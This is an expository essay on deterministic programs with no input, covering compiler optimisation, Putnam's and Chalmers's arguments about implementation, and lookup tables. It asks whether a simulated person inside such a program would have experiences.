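# Programs with no input and a fixed output: whether they execute, and what this means for simulated minds

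## What it means to run a program, and why a program without input is a puzzle

An inputless program is a deterministic computer program that receives nothing from outside once it has started. Its code and starting state fix everything it will do, so it can produce only one result. Such programs are common, such as one that prints the first thousand digits of pi. They are awkward for philosophy because other things can provide the same result with far less work. A slip of paper can show the thousand digits, and a film of the machine running can show the intermediate steps as well.

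No one objects to the substitution when only the digits matter, but simulated minds are a different case. Many philosophers and computer scientists hold that a computer could, in principle, simulate a person in enough detail for the simulation to have experiences. If that simulation needs no input, it too can run in only one way and give only one result, and it is then unclear what has to happen in the physical world for the experiences to occur. The theory of computation defines programs and their states exactly, which helps in stating the question, but it doesn't settle what it takes for a physical object to carry out a program, and philosophers disagree about that.

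### Programs, states and traces

A program is a list of instructions that does nothing on its own. In the textbook chapter *The Abstraction*, Arpaci-Dusseau calls it "a lifeless thing" that sits on the disk, and uses the word "process" only for a program that is running. At any instant, a running program has a state: the contents of the memory and of the small stores inside the processor, and a marker for the next instruction.

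A simple program might keep two numbers, a counter that starts at 1 and a total that starts at 0. At each step it adds the counter to the total and then raises the counter by one. When the counter reaches 5, it prints the total and stops. Written as pairs of counter and total, its states are (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 6) and (5, 10), and then it prints 10. The ordered list of states is the trace of the run. The output is what the program delivers to the outside, which here is the printed 10. If the program had started by waiting for someone to type how far to count, the typed number would have been its input.

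The example is also deterministic, meaning that each state, together with any input, leaves exactly one possible next state. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this the defining feature of what he called an automatic machine. His machine has a finite table of rules and a paper tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. He set aside "choice machines", which halt at certain points until an outside operator makes a decision. He called a full description of the machine at one moment (the symbols on the tape, the square being scanned and the machine's internal condition) a complete configuration. For one of his examples he wrote out the first few complete configurations in order, which is a trace in the sense used here. His examples, the first Turing machines, start on a blank tape and so are programs without input.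 The simplest prints 0 and 1 alternately forever.

Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, puts the same idea compactly. He treats the whole memory of a computer as one very large whole number *n*, and one step of the machine as a function *f* that turns each such number into the next. A run is then the sequence *n*, *f*(*n*), *f*(*f*(*n*)), and so on, in which *f* and the first number determine every later term.

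### Writing the input into the code

Most useful programs take input, but anyone can turn a deterministic program with known input into one that takes none. In the counting example, a programmer replaces the instruction "wait for a number" with "use 4".

Jones and Gomard's *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation* describes a general version of this step. Suppose a program *p* takes two inputs, *d*₁ and *d*₂. If *d*₁ is available early, a tool can combine it with *p* to make a "residual" program *r*, which needs only *d*₂ and gives the same result: *r*(*d*₂) = *p*(*d*₁, *d*₂). If both inputs are available early, the residual program needs no input at all. This also works for inputs that arrive over time, because the programmer can store them in a list with the time at which each is due. Random choices can be handled similarly. A commenter on the computer scientist John Regehr's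 blog post *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* points out that a non-deterministic simulation amounts to a large family of deterministic ones, one for each way the choices might turn out.

Whether a physical process "has input" depends partly on where one draws the line around the program. Turing's universal machine starts with a description of another machine on its tape and prints whatever that machine would print. The universal machine has this description as its input, even if the machine it imitates has no input.

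Suppose that a simulated person sees and hears through a live camera and microphone. Engineers record a day of the feed, write the recording into the code, and restart the simulation from the same initial state. The simulated brain passes through the same states in the same order, but the program now has no input. Anyone who thinks that programs without input cannot support experience has to explain why moving the same data from the input into the code would end the experience. This puzzle arises for any run whose inputs are fixed in advance. The code still contains the machinery that would have handled a different day's input, although this machinery stays idle and someone could remove it.

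### Four things "it runs" can mean

An outsider can test whether a device is running the version of the counting program that takes input. If the outsider types 4, the device should print 10, and if they type 100, it should print 5050. A device that passes many such tests either adds or holds a very large table of answers. The version without input allows only one test, and a card with "10" written on it passes. A device can therefore run this version in one sense of "run" but not in others, although those senses normally go together.

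In the weakest physical sense, a program runs if the right output appears. The card satisfies this *output sense*. Few people would accept it as a general account of running, and David Chalmers (1996) illustrates why in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* with two finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite list of unstructured states and rules for moving between them. One prints zero whatever number it receives. The other exhaustively checks whether the number is prime, then prints zero either way. They always print the same thing, yet we would hardly say that a device built as the first is running the second.

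A stricter *sequence sense* requires the right states to occur in the right order. If someone writes the five pairs of the counting example on five cards, stacks them in order, and turns them over one by one, the whole trace occurs as this sense requires. This is a replay, a process that reproduces a trace from a record. People disagree about replays, and some have mixed views themselves. In the discussion under *The conscious tape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter insists that a full log of a program is not the program but grants that a machine replaying the log would reproduce the original's consciousness.

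The cards lack a link between one state and the next. In the *causal sense*, a program runs only if earlier states bring about later ones by the program's rules. If someone changes the total in the third state from 3 to 5, a machine that adds will go on to (4, 8) and (5, 12) and print 12. If they make the same change on the third card, the fourth card still reads (4, 6) because it was already there.

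Finally, a program may "run" only in the *mathematical sense*, meaning that its course exists as an abstract object, just as the thousandth digit of pi exists whether or not anybody has worked it out. People would not ordinarily call this running, but some writers think it is all that the inhabitants of a simulation need. Tegmark argues that a simulating computer must specify a history but need not compute it. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, goes further and treats simulations as windows onto worlds that exist anyway.

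A run in the causal sense also produces the sequence and the output, so it meets the weaker senses too. The hard question is how much one can remove before experience is lost as well. A commenter on the LessWrong post *time panpsychism and substrate independence* describes what is lost at each step. Replacing a body with a computation loses the physics. Replacing the computation with something that merely behaves the same loses the computation's unused possibilities, and replacing an actual run with a notional one loses the fact that anything happened. The commenter adds that any of these losses could affect consciousness.

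### Implementation, and what would have happened

Implementation is philosophers' term for the relation between an abstract program and a physical computer that makes it true that the computer is running the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes the main accounts of this relation. On the most permissive, the simple mapping account, a physical system implements a program as long as its states can be paired with the program's states so that changes in one mirror changes in the other.

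This condition is very easy to satisfy. The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun whose temperature rises one degree at a time from T to T+3. If we pair the first and third temperatures with 0 and the other two with 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. A NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) produces the same sequence when its output feeds back into it. Hilary Putnam used a more general argument of this sort to conclude that any ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton.

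The usual remedy is to consider also what the system would have done had its state or input been different. Facts of this kind make up its counterfactual structure. Consider a thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. One night the room never gets above 17, and the heating stays on until morning. The room next door is just as cold, and its heating also stays on, but the thermostat there is broken, with its contacts stuck together. A complete record of temperatures and switch positions would be the same for both flats. Only the first thermostat works, because it would have switched the heating off if the room had warmed to 22, and the broken one would not. The rock lacks the required counterfactual structure. If it were put at temperature T in the evening, it may well cool instead of warming as it did in the morning, because the sun drove the morning's changes.

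Chalmers's definition of implementation requires that, for every transition from P to Q in the automaton's rules, if the physical system is in a state corresponding to P, this causes it to go into a state corresponding to Q. The requirement covers even transitions that never occur on the run in question. For Chalmers, a system that matches only the transitions that do occur has reproduced a trace, but falls well short of implementing the automaton.

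This remedy is harder to apply to programs without input. The thermostat's counterfactuals mostly concern its input, the room's temperature. If one closed program simulates both the thermostat and the room, there is no outside temperature to vary. We can still say what would have followed if part of the memory had held a different value, but whether that is enough depends on the program's internal structure. Chalmers thinks it is not enough for automata with unstructured states. Without input, such a machine has at best a few unbranching paths, each ending in a cycle, and he considers this structure far too trivial to specify a mind. He writes, "Cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way." In his view, a wind-up toy or a videotape of his life would not be a cognitive system even if it passed through the right sequence of states.

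### Why computationalism needs an answer

Computationalism, as the term is used here, is the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind or a conscious experience. Chalmers states the core of the view as the claim that there is some class of automata such that *any* implementation of one of them has a mind. This claim is only as definite as the word "implementation". If rocks implement every automaton, then rocks have minds. If a replay counts as an implementation, then playing back a record of a person's brain states produces that person's experiences again. Experiences also happen at particular times and to particular subjects, so a computationalist must be able to say whether a given machine is running a given program at a given time.

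*The conscious tape* presents a dilemma. If consciousness is something that a program computes, then what matters is the output, which can lie motionless on a tape. If consciousness is the computing itself, then two programs with the same output could differ in whether they are conscious, and the post expresses doubt that a computational analysis could ever detect such a difference. The second objection looks weaker. Chalmers's two zero-printing machines always give the same output but have different computational descriptions, and his version of computationalism concerns which automaton a system implements, regardless of its output. The view that consciousness is the computing itself is therefore coherent, but it depends entirely on the account of implementation.

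### One day and one word

The simplest version of the puzzle involves two programs. The first, Day, simulates a woman from when she wakes until she falls asleep that night, along with her flat, her street and everyone she meets. It takes no input. She burns her hand on a pan at breakfast, and the pain lasts for most of the morning. When she falls asleep, the program prints "done" and halts. The second program, Word, only prints "done" and halts.

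Day is what Moravec calls a closed, self-contained entity, a program in some dark corner "giving no external hint" of the life inside. It takes longer to run than Word and uses more electricity, but neither difference is part of its output. The two programs have equivalent output, and we can't use input to distinguish them because neither accepts any.

Most people at first think the difference is enormous. Day has a state of the simulated brain for each moment of the morning, and each state brings about the next, while nothing in Word corresponds to the woman. It seems absurd that her pain should depend on whether anyone outside learns of it. One of Regehr's commenters dismisses the reply that her day exists in mathematics regardless. If he punches someone, he says, he wants to know whether the punch he has just thrown, "here and now", made an impact, and it doesn't help to hear that all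 possible punches exist somewhere.

But some considerations point the other way. Everything that happens in Day was settled before the machine was switched on. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, may sometimes replace a long calculation with its answer, and programmers would ordinarily still call the result the same program. Another of Regehr's commenters thinks it is obvious that running a deterministic simulation makes no difference, because it can go through only one sequence of states. It is also hard to draw a line between Day and Word, because there could be programs in between that skip a few steps, look up a few results, or play back the afternoon from a record.

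A commenter on *The conscious tape* asks whether you would have a duty to turn on a dormant machine with no input devices if its program would amount to someone who matters morally. The machine's state after *N* steps follows from its starting state and *N*, so perhaps it would be enough to start a counter and declare the machine to be running. And if you need not turn it on, you might as well destroy it, since its course exists in the abstract whatever you do. Someone replies by asking whether, with a comatose patient, it would be enough to start a stopwatch and declare the patient well. The first commenter answers that a patient who woke would interact with the world, and her actions would depend on what she found there. In the commenter's view, a better comparison is a patient with no senses and no prospect of regaining them, who would wake to dreams and solitude, each moment following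 from the last. The commenter admits that it is unclear whether one ought to wake her.

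## A program reduced to its answer before it starts

A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 can work like the smaller counting program, with a hundred additions instead of four. Its trace ends at (101, 5050), and it prints 5050. Since it takes no input, the single instruction "print 5050" gives the same result. Many compilers replace a loop like this one with its answer when they translate the program, so a user who launches it may be running only that instruction.

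The compiler may produce the replacement by running the loop while it builds the program, or by using the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives 5050 without the hundred additions. Or a programmer may run the original once and type the answer into a new program. The method hardly matters for a sum, but it may determine whether anyone ever burnt her hand in Day, the program that simulates a woman's whole day and then prints "done".

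### Performing the loop during the build

The simplest technique is constant folding, in which the compiler evaluates an expression whose values are already known. In an example from the tutorial *The as-if rule and compile-time optimization*, a program prints 3 + 4. Translated literally, the program would repeat the addition every time it ran. With constant folding, the compiler does the addition once and stores 7. It can then substitute 7 wherever the program uses that result, which may create more expressions that can be folded.

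Loops take a little more work to evaluate in advance. Modular's *Compile-time evaluation*, part of the documentation for the programming language Mojo, describes two methods. The compiler can replace a loop with successive copies of its body, each with its own fixed number. For the sum, this produces a hundred additions, which folding can work through in order: 0 + 1 is 1, 1 + 2 is 3, 3 + 3 is 6. Or the compiler can pass a whole function to an interpreter, a component that carries out a program's instructions directly. The interpreter runs the function "almost like it was a small separate program" and returns the value. The compiler does not run code that depends on the execution environment, such as reading or writing files, so the answer can be computed before launch, but the program must still run to output it.

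If the compiler works like this, the original computation did happen, on the machine that built the program and perhaps months before the first launch. It happened only once, however many people launch the result. An interpreter that executes the loop goes through every pair from (1, 0) to (101, 5050), and each pair causes the next according to the program's rules, so this is a run even in the causal sense.

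Partial evaluation extends the technique to programs whose input the compiler knows only in part. Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, the revised version of a 1971 article, gives the example *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* × (*x* × *x* + *x* + *y* + 1) + *y* × *y*. If *x* is 1, the terms in the bracket other than *y* add up to 3, and the function simplifies to 1 × (3 + *y*) + *y* × *y*. Each use of the shorter version saves one multiplication and two additions. However, the tool has to do those operations once beforehand, with some overhead, to find the 3, so partial evaluation saves time only if someone uses the function for enough values of *y*.

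A program without input is the limiting case of partial evaluation. *Tutorial Notes on Partial Evaluation*, by Consel and Danvy, explains that when a partial evaluator specialises a program to all of its input, it in effect runs the program and leaves a residual program that returns the result. A partial evaluator must therefore contain an interpreter.

Futamura's main result further blurs the distinction between building and running a program. An interpreter is a program with two inputs, the text of another program and the data for that program. Specialising the interpreter to the text alone produces a translation of the text, which is what a compiler produces. If we specialise it to both the text and the data, we have run the program. Compiling and running can thus be the same process stopped at different points, and it stops early only because some data are still missing. A program with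 no input has no missing data, so a thorough compiler can compute the answer during the build. If it did this to Day by stepping through the simulation, a computationalist would have to say that the woman lived her day during the build. The finished file would be Word, the program that only prints "done".

### Using a formula, or copying the answer

Compilers can also compute sums in fewer steps. In *When compilers surprise you* (2025), Matt Godbolt reports how two widely used compilers, GCC and Clang, compiled a function he wrote to add all the whole numbers below a given value *v*. GCC kept a loop but added two numbers on each pass. For the numbers from 1 to 100, such a loop takes fifty passes, and its total goes 3, 10, 21, 36 and so on. The totals 1, 6, 15 and so on never occur, so half of the original trace is missing. Clang produced no loop. Its instructions compute *v* + (*v* − 1)(*v*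 − 2)/2 − 1, which simplifies to *v*(*v* − 1)/2. When *v* is 101, so that the last number added is 100, this is 101 + 4950 − 1, or 5050.

With the formula, the hundred additions do not happen anywhere. A proof shows that the formula is correct. If you write the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row and write them backwards underneath, each of the hundred columns adds up to 101. The two rows together add up to 10,100, so one row adds up to 5,050. The proof works for every *n* and contains no running totals, so even the person who first thought of it need not have gone through the trace.

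A small difference in how a loop is written can determine whether the compiler replaces it with a formula. In *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula*, a discussion on a forum for the programming language Rust, a contributor compares two handwritten loops. The compiler turns the loop that runs while the counter is less than *n* into a formula, but keeps the one that runs while the counter is less than or equal to *n* as a loop. Few programmers would realize that their choice of comparison affects whether the additions take place.

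If the programmer copies the answer instead, the additions happened when the original program ran, on whichever machine ran it. Any error in that run carries over to the copy. If a memory error had changed the total to 5060, the new program would print 5060 every time. Later changes to the loop don't affect the copy. If someone changes the 100 in the original text to 101 and rebuilds that program, it prints 5151, but the copy still prints 5050.

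The finished programs can still be identical, byte for byte. *Hands-On High Performance Programming with Qt 5* shows a compiler replacing a call to a summing function, with the fixed argument 20, with an instruction that loads the number 190. The instruction would be the same whether the compiler went through the sum or used a shortcut, so one has to check the file's history to find out whether the original computation took place.

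### What a compiler has to preserve

Compilers may do all this because they only have to preserve a program's outward effects. *General principles*, a chapter in the working draft of the C++ standard, describes an abstract machine that carries out a program step by step, but requires real implementations to match only the machine's "observable behavior". This consists of the data the program writes to files, the order of prompts and replies on interactive devices, and the use of specially marked variables. Programmers call this the as-if rule, because a compiler may disregard any other requirement as long as the result is as if it had obeyed. A footnote adds that an implementation need not evaluate part of an expression if it can deduce that the value is not used and that the evaluation has no observable side effects.

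The list doesn't include the running totals of the sum or the time the program takes. Developers often pause a program to inspect its variables, but according to the tutorial on the as-if rule, the debugging tool can't find a variable that the compiler has removed. Developers therefore usually turn optimisation off while looking for faults and on for the version they release. The same source code then produces two programs, and only the unoptimised one passes through the states its author described.

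Chalmers compares two automata that print zero, one of which also tests for primes. Suppose a programmer writes that one in C++, with 97 fixed as the number to test. Because nothing uses the result, the rule allows an optimiser to delete the whole test, a step known as dead code elimination. This leaves the simpler automaton, which only prints zero. A programmer who writes a program with the right internal structure therefore can't assume that the computer running it will have that structure.

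Day is in the same position as the prime tester. It prints "done" whatever happens to the woman. An optimiser could delete the simulation of her without running any of it, if it could prove that the simulation ends, or if the language let it assume so. This is a more drastic change than running the loop early, because the compiler doesn't have to compute any of her day.

C++ lets a programmer protect the additions by declaring the running total "volatile". The compiled program must then carry out every read and write of the total strictly as the abstract machine would. The compiler also can't assume that memory still holds the value the program last wrote, because something outside the program might have changed it, so it has to keep each addition and apply it to whatever value the program reads. The declaration thus makes the program's own memory a possible source of input. Printing every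 total would protect less. The compiler could store the list 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and the user would see all the totals in the right order even though the launched program had added nothing.

### Limits on reducing a program to its answer

No general method can reduce every inputless program to its answer before it starts. Suppose one existed, called Reduce, which took the text of any inputless program and always finished, reporting either the program's output or that the program never halts. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program *p* as input. Contrary makes an inputless program by writing this text into *p* as *p*'s fixed input, then gives the result to Reduce. If Reduce reports that the program halts, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Reduce reports that it never halts, Contrary stops.

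When we give Contrary its own text, the program it passes to Reduce is Contrary with that text written in, which is the same computation that is already running. Contrary halts if Reduce's output is that it doesn't, and runs for ever if Reduce's output is that it halts. Either way Reduce is wrong, so no such method exists. Arguments of this kind go back to Turing's 1936 paper, and the question of whether a given program ever stops is now called the halting problem.

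A compiler can always run the program and wait. *Ahead-of-Time eval*, a proposal in language design, would require compilers to compute in advance every value that they can. An expression that never finishes would then stall compilation instead of the program's launch, which the proposal suggests could even be useful because the fault is found sooner. Futamura's method has a further difficulty when some input is missing. If a test depends on the missing values, the tool follows both branches and can get stuck in one that the real program would never enter. Programs with no input avoid this problem because every test has a known result. Day is described as halting, so anyone with enough patience could reduce it to its answer. The halting problem rules out a reduction procedure that is certain to finish on every program.

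Even when an answer exists, it may take a long time to compute. The physicist Charles Bennett introduced a measure of this time called logical depth. As *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explains, the logical depth of a string of symbols is roughly the time a universal Turing machine takes to produce it from its shortest description. A string of a million 1s is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest description is more or less the string itself and the machine only has to copy it. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to compute from it. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) repeats Bennett's example of the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. That phrase is a short description of the factor, but getting from it to the digits takes far more work than calculating 2¹³⁶ + 1 itself.

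Bennett also proved what he called a slow-growth law. According to the blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot convert shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast process with random steps can do so only with low probability. The text of a short program is shallow, but if its output is very deep, a program that just prints that output is also very deep, so no compiler can quickly turn the first program into the second. Either the build takes a long time, or the answer comes from somewhere else, where the work has already been done. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes Bennett's view that the value of a message lies in such "buried redundancy", things that the receiver could in principle have worked out unaided, but only with considerable effort.

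Depth is poorly suited to proving that a simulation took place, because it is a property of the output. The outputs 5050, zero and "done" are all shallow, however long the programs that print them take. Day may need years of computing time to print "done", which anyone can type in a second. When an output is deep, its depth is evidence that a long computation happened, but not necessarily the one in question. For example, a different algorithm may have found the same prime factor by quite different steps.

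### The lookup table and where it came from

Programmers sometimes store all the answers to a problem in advance. A program that multiplies any two whole numbers from 1 to 100 can calculate the product each time or look it up in a table of 10,000 entries. The philosopher Ned Block used such a table in a thought experiment in his 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. As Chalmers describes it, the giant lookup table is a tree that lists an output for each series of inputs, so a machine that only looks up outputs could match the behaviour of a person. Most people who consider it conclude that the machine has no mind, and that having a mind therefore requires more than giving the right outputs.

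Chalmers argues that an infinite table raises a problem for automata whose states have no inner structure. The table forms a tree with a separate place for every history of inputs, and one can pair these places with the states of any automaton that behaves in the same way. The table would then implement the automaton, so if implementing the automaton is enough for a mind, the table has one. He calls this result "troubling" and gives it as one reason for preferring automata whose states have separate parts.

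In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that the usual kind of lookup table, covering conversations of only twenty ten-word remarks with a vocabulary of 850 words, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. The table for an inputless program has one row. The row contains 5050 for the sum and "done" for Day, so Word is the complete lookup table for Day. Objections to the thought experiment based on the table's size or physical possibility therefore do not apply here.

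Yudkowsky agrees that a lookup table is not conscious, but he denies that it shows talk about consciousness arising without a mind. He argues that a table containing all of a particular person's answers is wildly improbable, so we should ask how it came to exist. The obvious way to make one is to take a specification of a human brain and compute its response to every possible input. That would create enormous numbers of people, many of them in pain or mad, and the table would pass on what they had said, as a mobile phone passes on a caller's words. If someone instead picks the right table out of a vast bin of random ones, the mind is in whatever picked it. If the philosopher insists that the draw was pure luck, he argues, the philosopher has still specified the lucky outcome, so the table's talk about consciousness originates in the philosopher's own mind.

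He finally considers a table that someone drew by pure chance, and says he thinks it would not be conscious, since "there's got to be more to it than inputs and outputs". Block meant his table to bring out this same intuition, so it can't count as an independent argument. One commenter under the post says he has no problem with a conscious lookup table. Bennett's law may explain why the lucky draw seems like cheating, since a quick random process is very unlikely, though still able, to produce something deep.

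The argument about origins works well for two of the ways of removing the loop. If the compiler performed the additions during the build, we can trace the 5050 to the build machine and find all hundred additions there. If a programmer copied the answer, we can trace it to the earlier run. Suppose that Day printed the woman's diary instead of a single word, and that we found a program consisting only of "print" and the text of the diary. Whether the compiler had computed that text or a programmer had copied it, Yudkowsky could say that the diary describes a pain somebody felt earlier, perhaps on another machine, and that printing it adds no further pain.

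This reply doesn't work against the formula. If we trace the 5050 back through Clang's instructions, we come to the engineers who wrote the compiler and the mathematicians who proved the formula. They had minds, but none of them need ever have added the numbers from 1 to 100. Similarly, if a formula gave the text of the diary without passing through the states of the woman's brain, Yudkowsky's search would end with whoever discovered the formula, not with the woman. He could answer that nobody could find such a formula without working through her day in some form. The dispute would then be about whether working out a program's result amounts to running it. For sums, at least, working out the result doesn't require the same steps. No one knows of a formula that would do this for a brain, but the argument about origins doesn't rule one out.

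The original Day raises a simpler difficulty. Yudkowsky starts from speech so improbable that only a mind could account for it, whereas any programmer might type "done". If we find a copy of Word and trace its output back to its source, we find only that a programmer typed it, even if the programmer meant to simulate a woman and an optimiser removed her from the program.

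## A clock that passes through every state of a program

Word has the same output as Day but none of its states. An ordinary clock seems able to go through all of Day's states without printing anything, if we pair its readings with those states so that they follow the woman's whole day in order. This argument goes back to an appendix in Hilary Putnam's 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, where he presents as a theorem that every ordinary open system, meaning any object exposed to outside influences, implements every finite-state automaton without input or output. As quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), the theorem covers any number of steps and any stretch of time that divides into that many parts.

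A computer running Day has a finite memory, so it counts as such an automaton if we treat each total state of its memory as one state of the automaton. If Putnam is right, a rock also runs Day, and can do so in seven minutes.

### Seven minutes of a rock

Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates forever between two states, A and B. If it changes state once a minute, it goes through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam has to find this sequence in an arbitrary object, such as a rock.

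Putnam starts from the principle that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks constantly reaches it. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the principle for the sake of argument. Putnam then divides the period into minutes and, for each minute, collects all the total states that the rock passes through. This gives seven collections, *s*₁ to *s*₇, which don't overlap because no total state recurs. He defines the rock as being in state *a* when its total state belongs to *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and in state *b* when it belongs to *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆. The rock therefore goes through *abababa*, which is the automaton's sequence if *a* stands for A and *b* for B.

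Some readers object that these states change with time. Chalmers thinks they have misread the argument, because the times only pick out the states, as "the mayor in 1950" picks out someone who is the same person in any year. The recipe also works for other automata. Five minutes of the rock are enough for the counting program, with one collection for each pair from (1, 0) to (5, 10). For Day, we would divide the time more finely.

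Putnam also needs *a* to cause *b*. He argues that a mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in *a*, and what the conditions at its boundary were then and afterwards, could use the laws of nature to work out the rock's later states.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that the being isn't entitled to know the later conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered total states that belong to none of the seven collections, in which case *a* would not have led to *b*. He thinks that assuming the actual surroundings throughout the next minute is no more interesting than assuming the rock's next state.

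Chalmers requires a condition he calls a strong conditional: if the system is in *a*, however it got there, it then goes into *b*. The rock satisfies only the weaker claim that *b* followed *a* each time between 12:00 and 12:07. He compares this with gravity. If bodies attracted each other only during those seven minutes, because of unusual conditions, the attraction would not be a law.

Putnam had considered a related objection, that the rock might have gone into *b* even if it had not been in *a*. He answered that such claims depend on how similar other possible worlds are to the actual one, and that this similarity is a vaguer notion than the one he was trying to explain. Chalmers's conditional avoids this problem because it covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in *a*, without ranking them by similarity.

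Chalmers also objects that his definition of implementation covers transitions that never occur. Suppose the automaton also has rules that take C to D and D to E. A machine started in A never reaches C, so Putnam's construction gives C no physical state. We could pick one arbitrarily, but we would have no reason to expect it to lead to a suitable next state. Unvisited states matter because an automaton's rules often cover several starting states, and a useful machine rarely visits all its states in one run. In Day, the unvisited states include the arrangements of memory in which the woman doesn't touch the pan.

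### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a slightly modified argument meets both of his objections. He defines a clock as any part of a system that reliably passes through a series of states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that has as many settings as needed and stays where it is set. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Chalmers proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless finite-state automaton, and that the strong conditionals hold even for states that never occur.

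The proof is easy to follow on a small machine whose rules take A to B, B to C, C to B, and D to C. If it starts in A, it goes A, B, C, B, C and so on, and never visits D. We write [*i*, *j*] for the physical state with the clock at reading *i* and the dial at setting *j*. The clock advances and the dial stays still, so [1, 1] leads to [2, 1] and then to [3, 1].

The dial is at 1 on the actual run. We let [1, 1] stand for A and the later readings stand for the states that follow A. Since D hasn't come up, we let [1, 2] stand for D and continue by the rules from there. With six clock readings, this gives:

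| Clock reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | C | B | C | B |
| Dial at 2 | D | C | B | C | B | C |

The automaton's state B now corresponds to the physical states [2, 1], [4, 1], [6, 1], [3, 2] and [5, 2]. C corresponds to [3, 1], [5, 1], [2, 2], [4, 2] and [6, 2], while A and D have one physical state each. Until the clock reaches 6, each tick takes the system from a B state to a C state or from a C state to a B state. The rule for D also holds, although the system is never in D, because if someone had set the dial to 2 and the clock to 1, the next tick would have taken the system to [2, 2], which stands for C. If other states were still missing, we would add a new dial setting for each in the same way.

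The last column is a problem because [6, 1] stands for B and so should lead to C. If the clock stops at 6, the system stays in B, and if the clock restarts from 1, the system goes to A. Chalmers avoids this by assuming a clock with an infinite series of readings, which he thinks most continuous systems probably contain. A run that halts is less of a problem because its final state leads only to itself, which a stopped clock can match.

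A large program doesn't need an implausibly large dial. If Day's memory has *n* bits, it has 2*ⁿ* possible states. A rock with *n* places that can each be scratched or unscratched has the same number of settings.

The clock and dial pass a version of the test that the stack of cards failed, in which someone changes the third total from 3 to 5. To put the clock into the altered state (3, 5), we turn the dial to a setting whose row begins with (3, 5) and reset the clock. The system then goes to (4, 8) and (5, 12), as the program requires. But we can't change the total alone, because no part of the clock stands for it. Chalmers uses this weakness when he turns to automata whose states have parts.

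### A line that ends in a loop

Chalmers uses the proof to support his view that inputless finite-state automata are too trivial to describe a mind. He doesn't conclude that clocks have minds. Each state has exactly one successor and the number of states is finite, so every run eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats. In the small machine, A leads into the loop of B and C, and D joins the same loop at C. Other automata of this kind may have more or longer lines and loops, but no state has more than one possible successor. According to Chalmers, this is why theorists of computation almost never use them.

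Described in this way, Day's run is a very long sequence of states, the last of which leads to itself. A program that counts down from a large number and then halts also runs through such a sequence, and the right starting number makes the two equally long. If we consider only the states they visit, the two programs are the same automaton with different labels. The description includes nothing about a hand or a pan, so a clock can match it without matching anything specific to the woman.

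Input matters because it lets one state have several successors. Suppose the small machine goes from B to C if it receives 0, and from B to D if it receives 1. The clock moves from [2, 1] to [3, 1] in either case, and [3, 1] can't stand for both C and D. Putnam accepted that his theorem doesn't extend to automata with input and output. He claimed instead that any system with the right relations between input and output realises the automaton. If so, on a computational theory of mind, having a mind would depend on behaviour alone.

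A system can also match this kind of branching if we replace the clock with a memory that lists every input so far. The memory is in one state after a 0 and another after a 1, so the first can stand for C and the second for D. Chalmers shows that any system with such a memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input-output relations as the system. A device that always prints zero would then also implement the prime tester if it had a dial and kept a list of its inputs. If minds depended on automata of this kind, two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

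The infinite lookup table raises the same problem, and Chalmers responds to both by looking for automata that are harder to match. Stricter conditions may not solve the problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a recent result by Sutter and colleagues as, in effect, an even stronger triviality argument. Also, anyone who knows the inputs in advance can write them into the code and remove the branching again. Bishop applies Putnam's argument to a robot in this way in *Dancing with pixies*.

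### Are the groups of states too unnatural?

Chalmers does not rely on many people's first objection to the rock, which is that *a* isn't a real physical state because its four separate minutes have nothing in common except that Putnam grouped them. If having a mind is objective, the distinction between natural and unnatural states would have to be objective too, and he doesn't see a suitable one. A single state of an ordinary computer can also cover physical arrangements that look very different. In a machine with virtual memory, which Chalmers mentions in another connection, a value may be stored wherever there is free space, so many different arrangements can all represent a total of 6.

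*A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) aims to find an algorithm that identifies which automaton a physical system "naturally" implements, with an emphasis on practical use. This seems sensible for engineers, who want to know what they can compute with a piece of matter. It helps less with Day, because the woman's pain presumably doesn't depend on whether her computer is useful to anyone.

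*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) rejects accounts that treat computation as just a formal mapping onto a table of transitions, whatever the mechanism. It holds that consciousness requires more than such a mapping, even if computation does not. This seems a more promising way to exclude the clock, because its mechanism is the same whichever program we pair it with. But we would still have to say which features of a mechanism matter.

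### Does the interpreter do the computing?

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone who knew the right mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display a program's output. But finding the mapping might involve doing all the computation that the rock was supposed to do.

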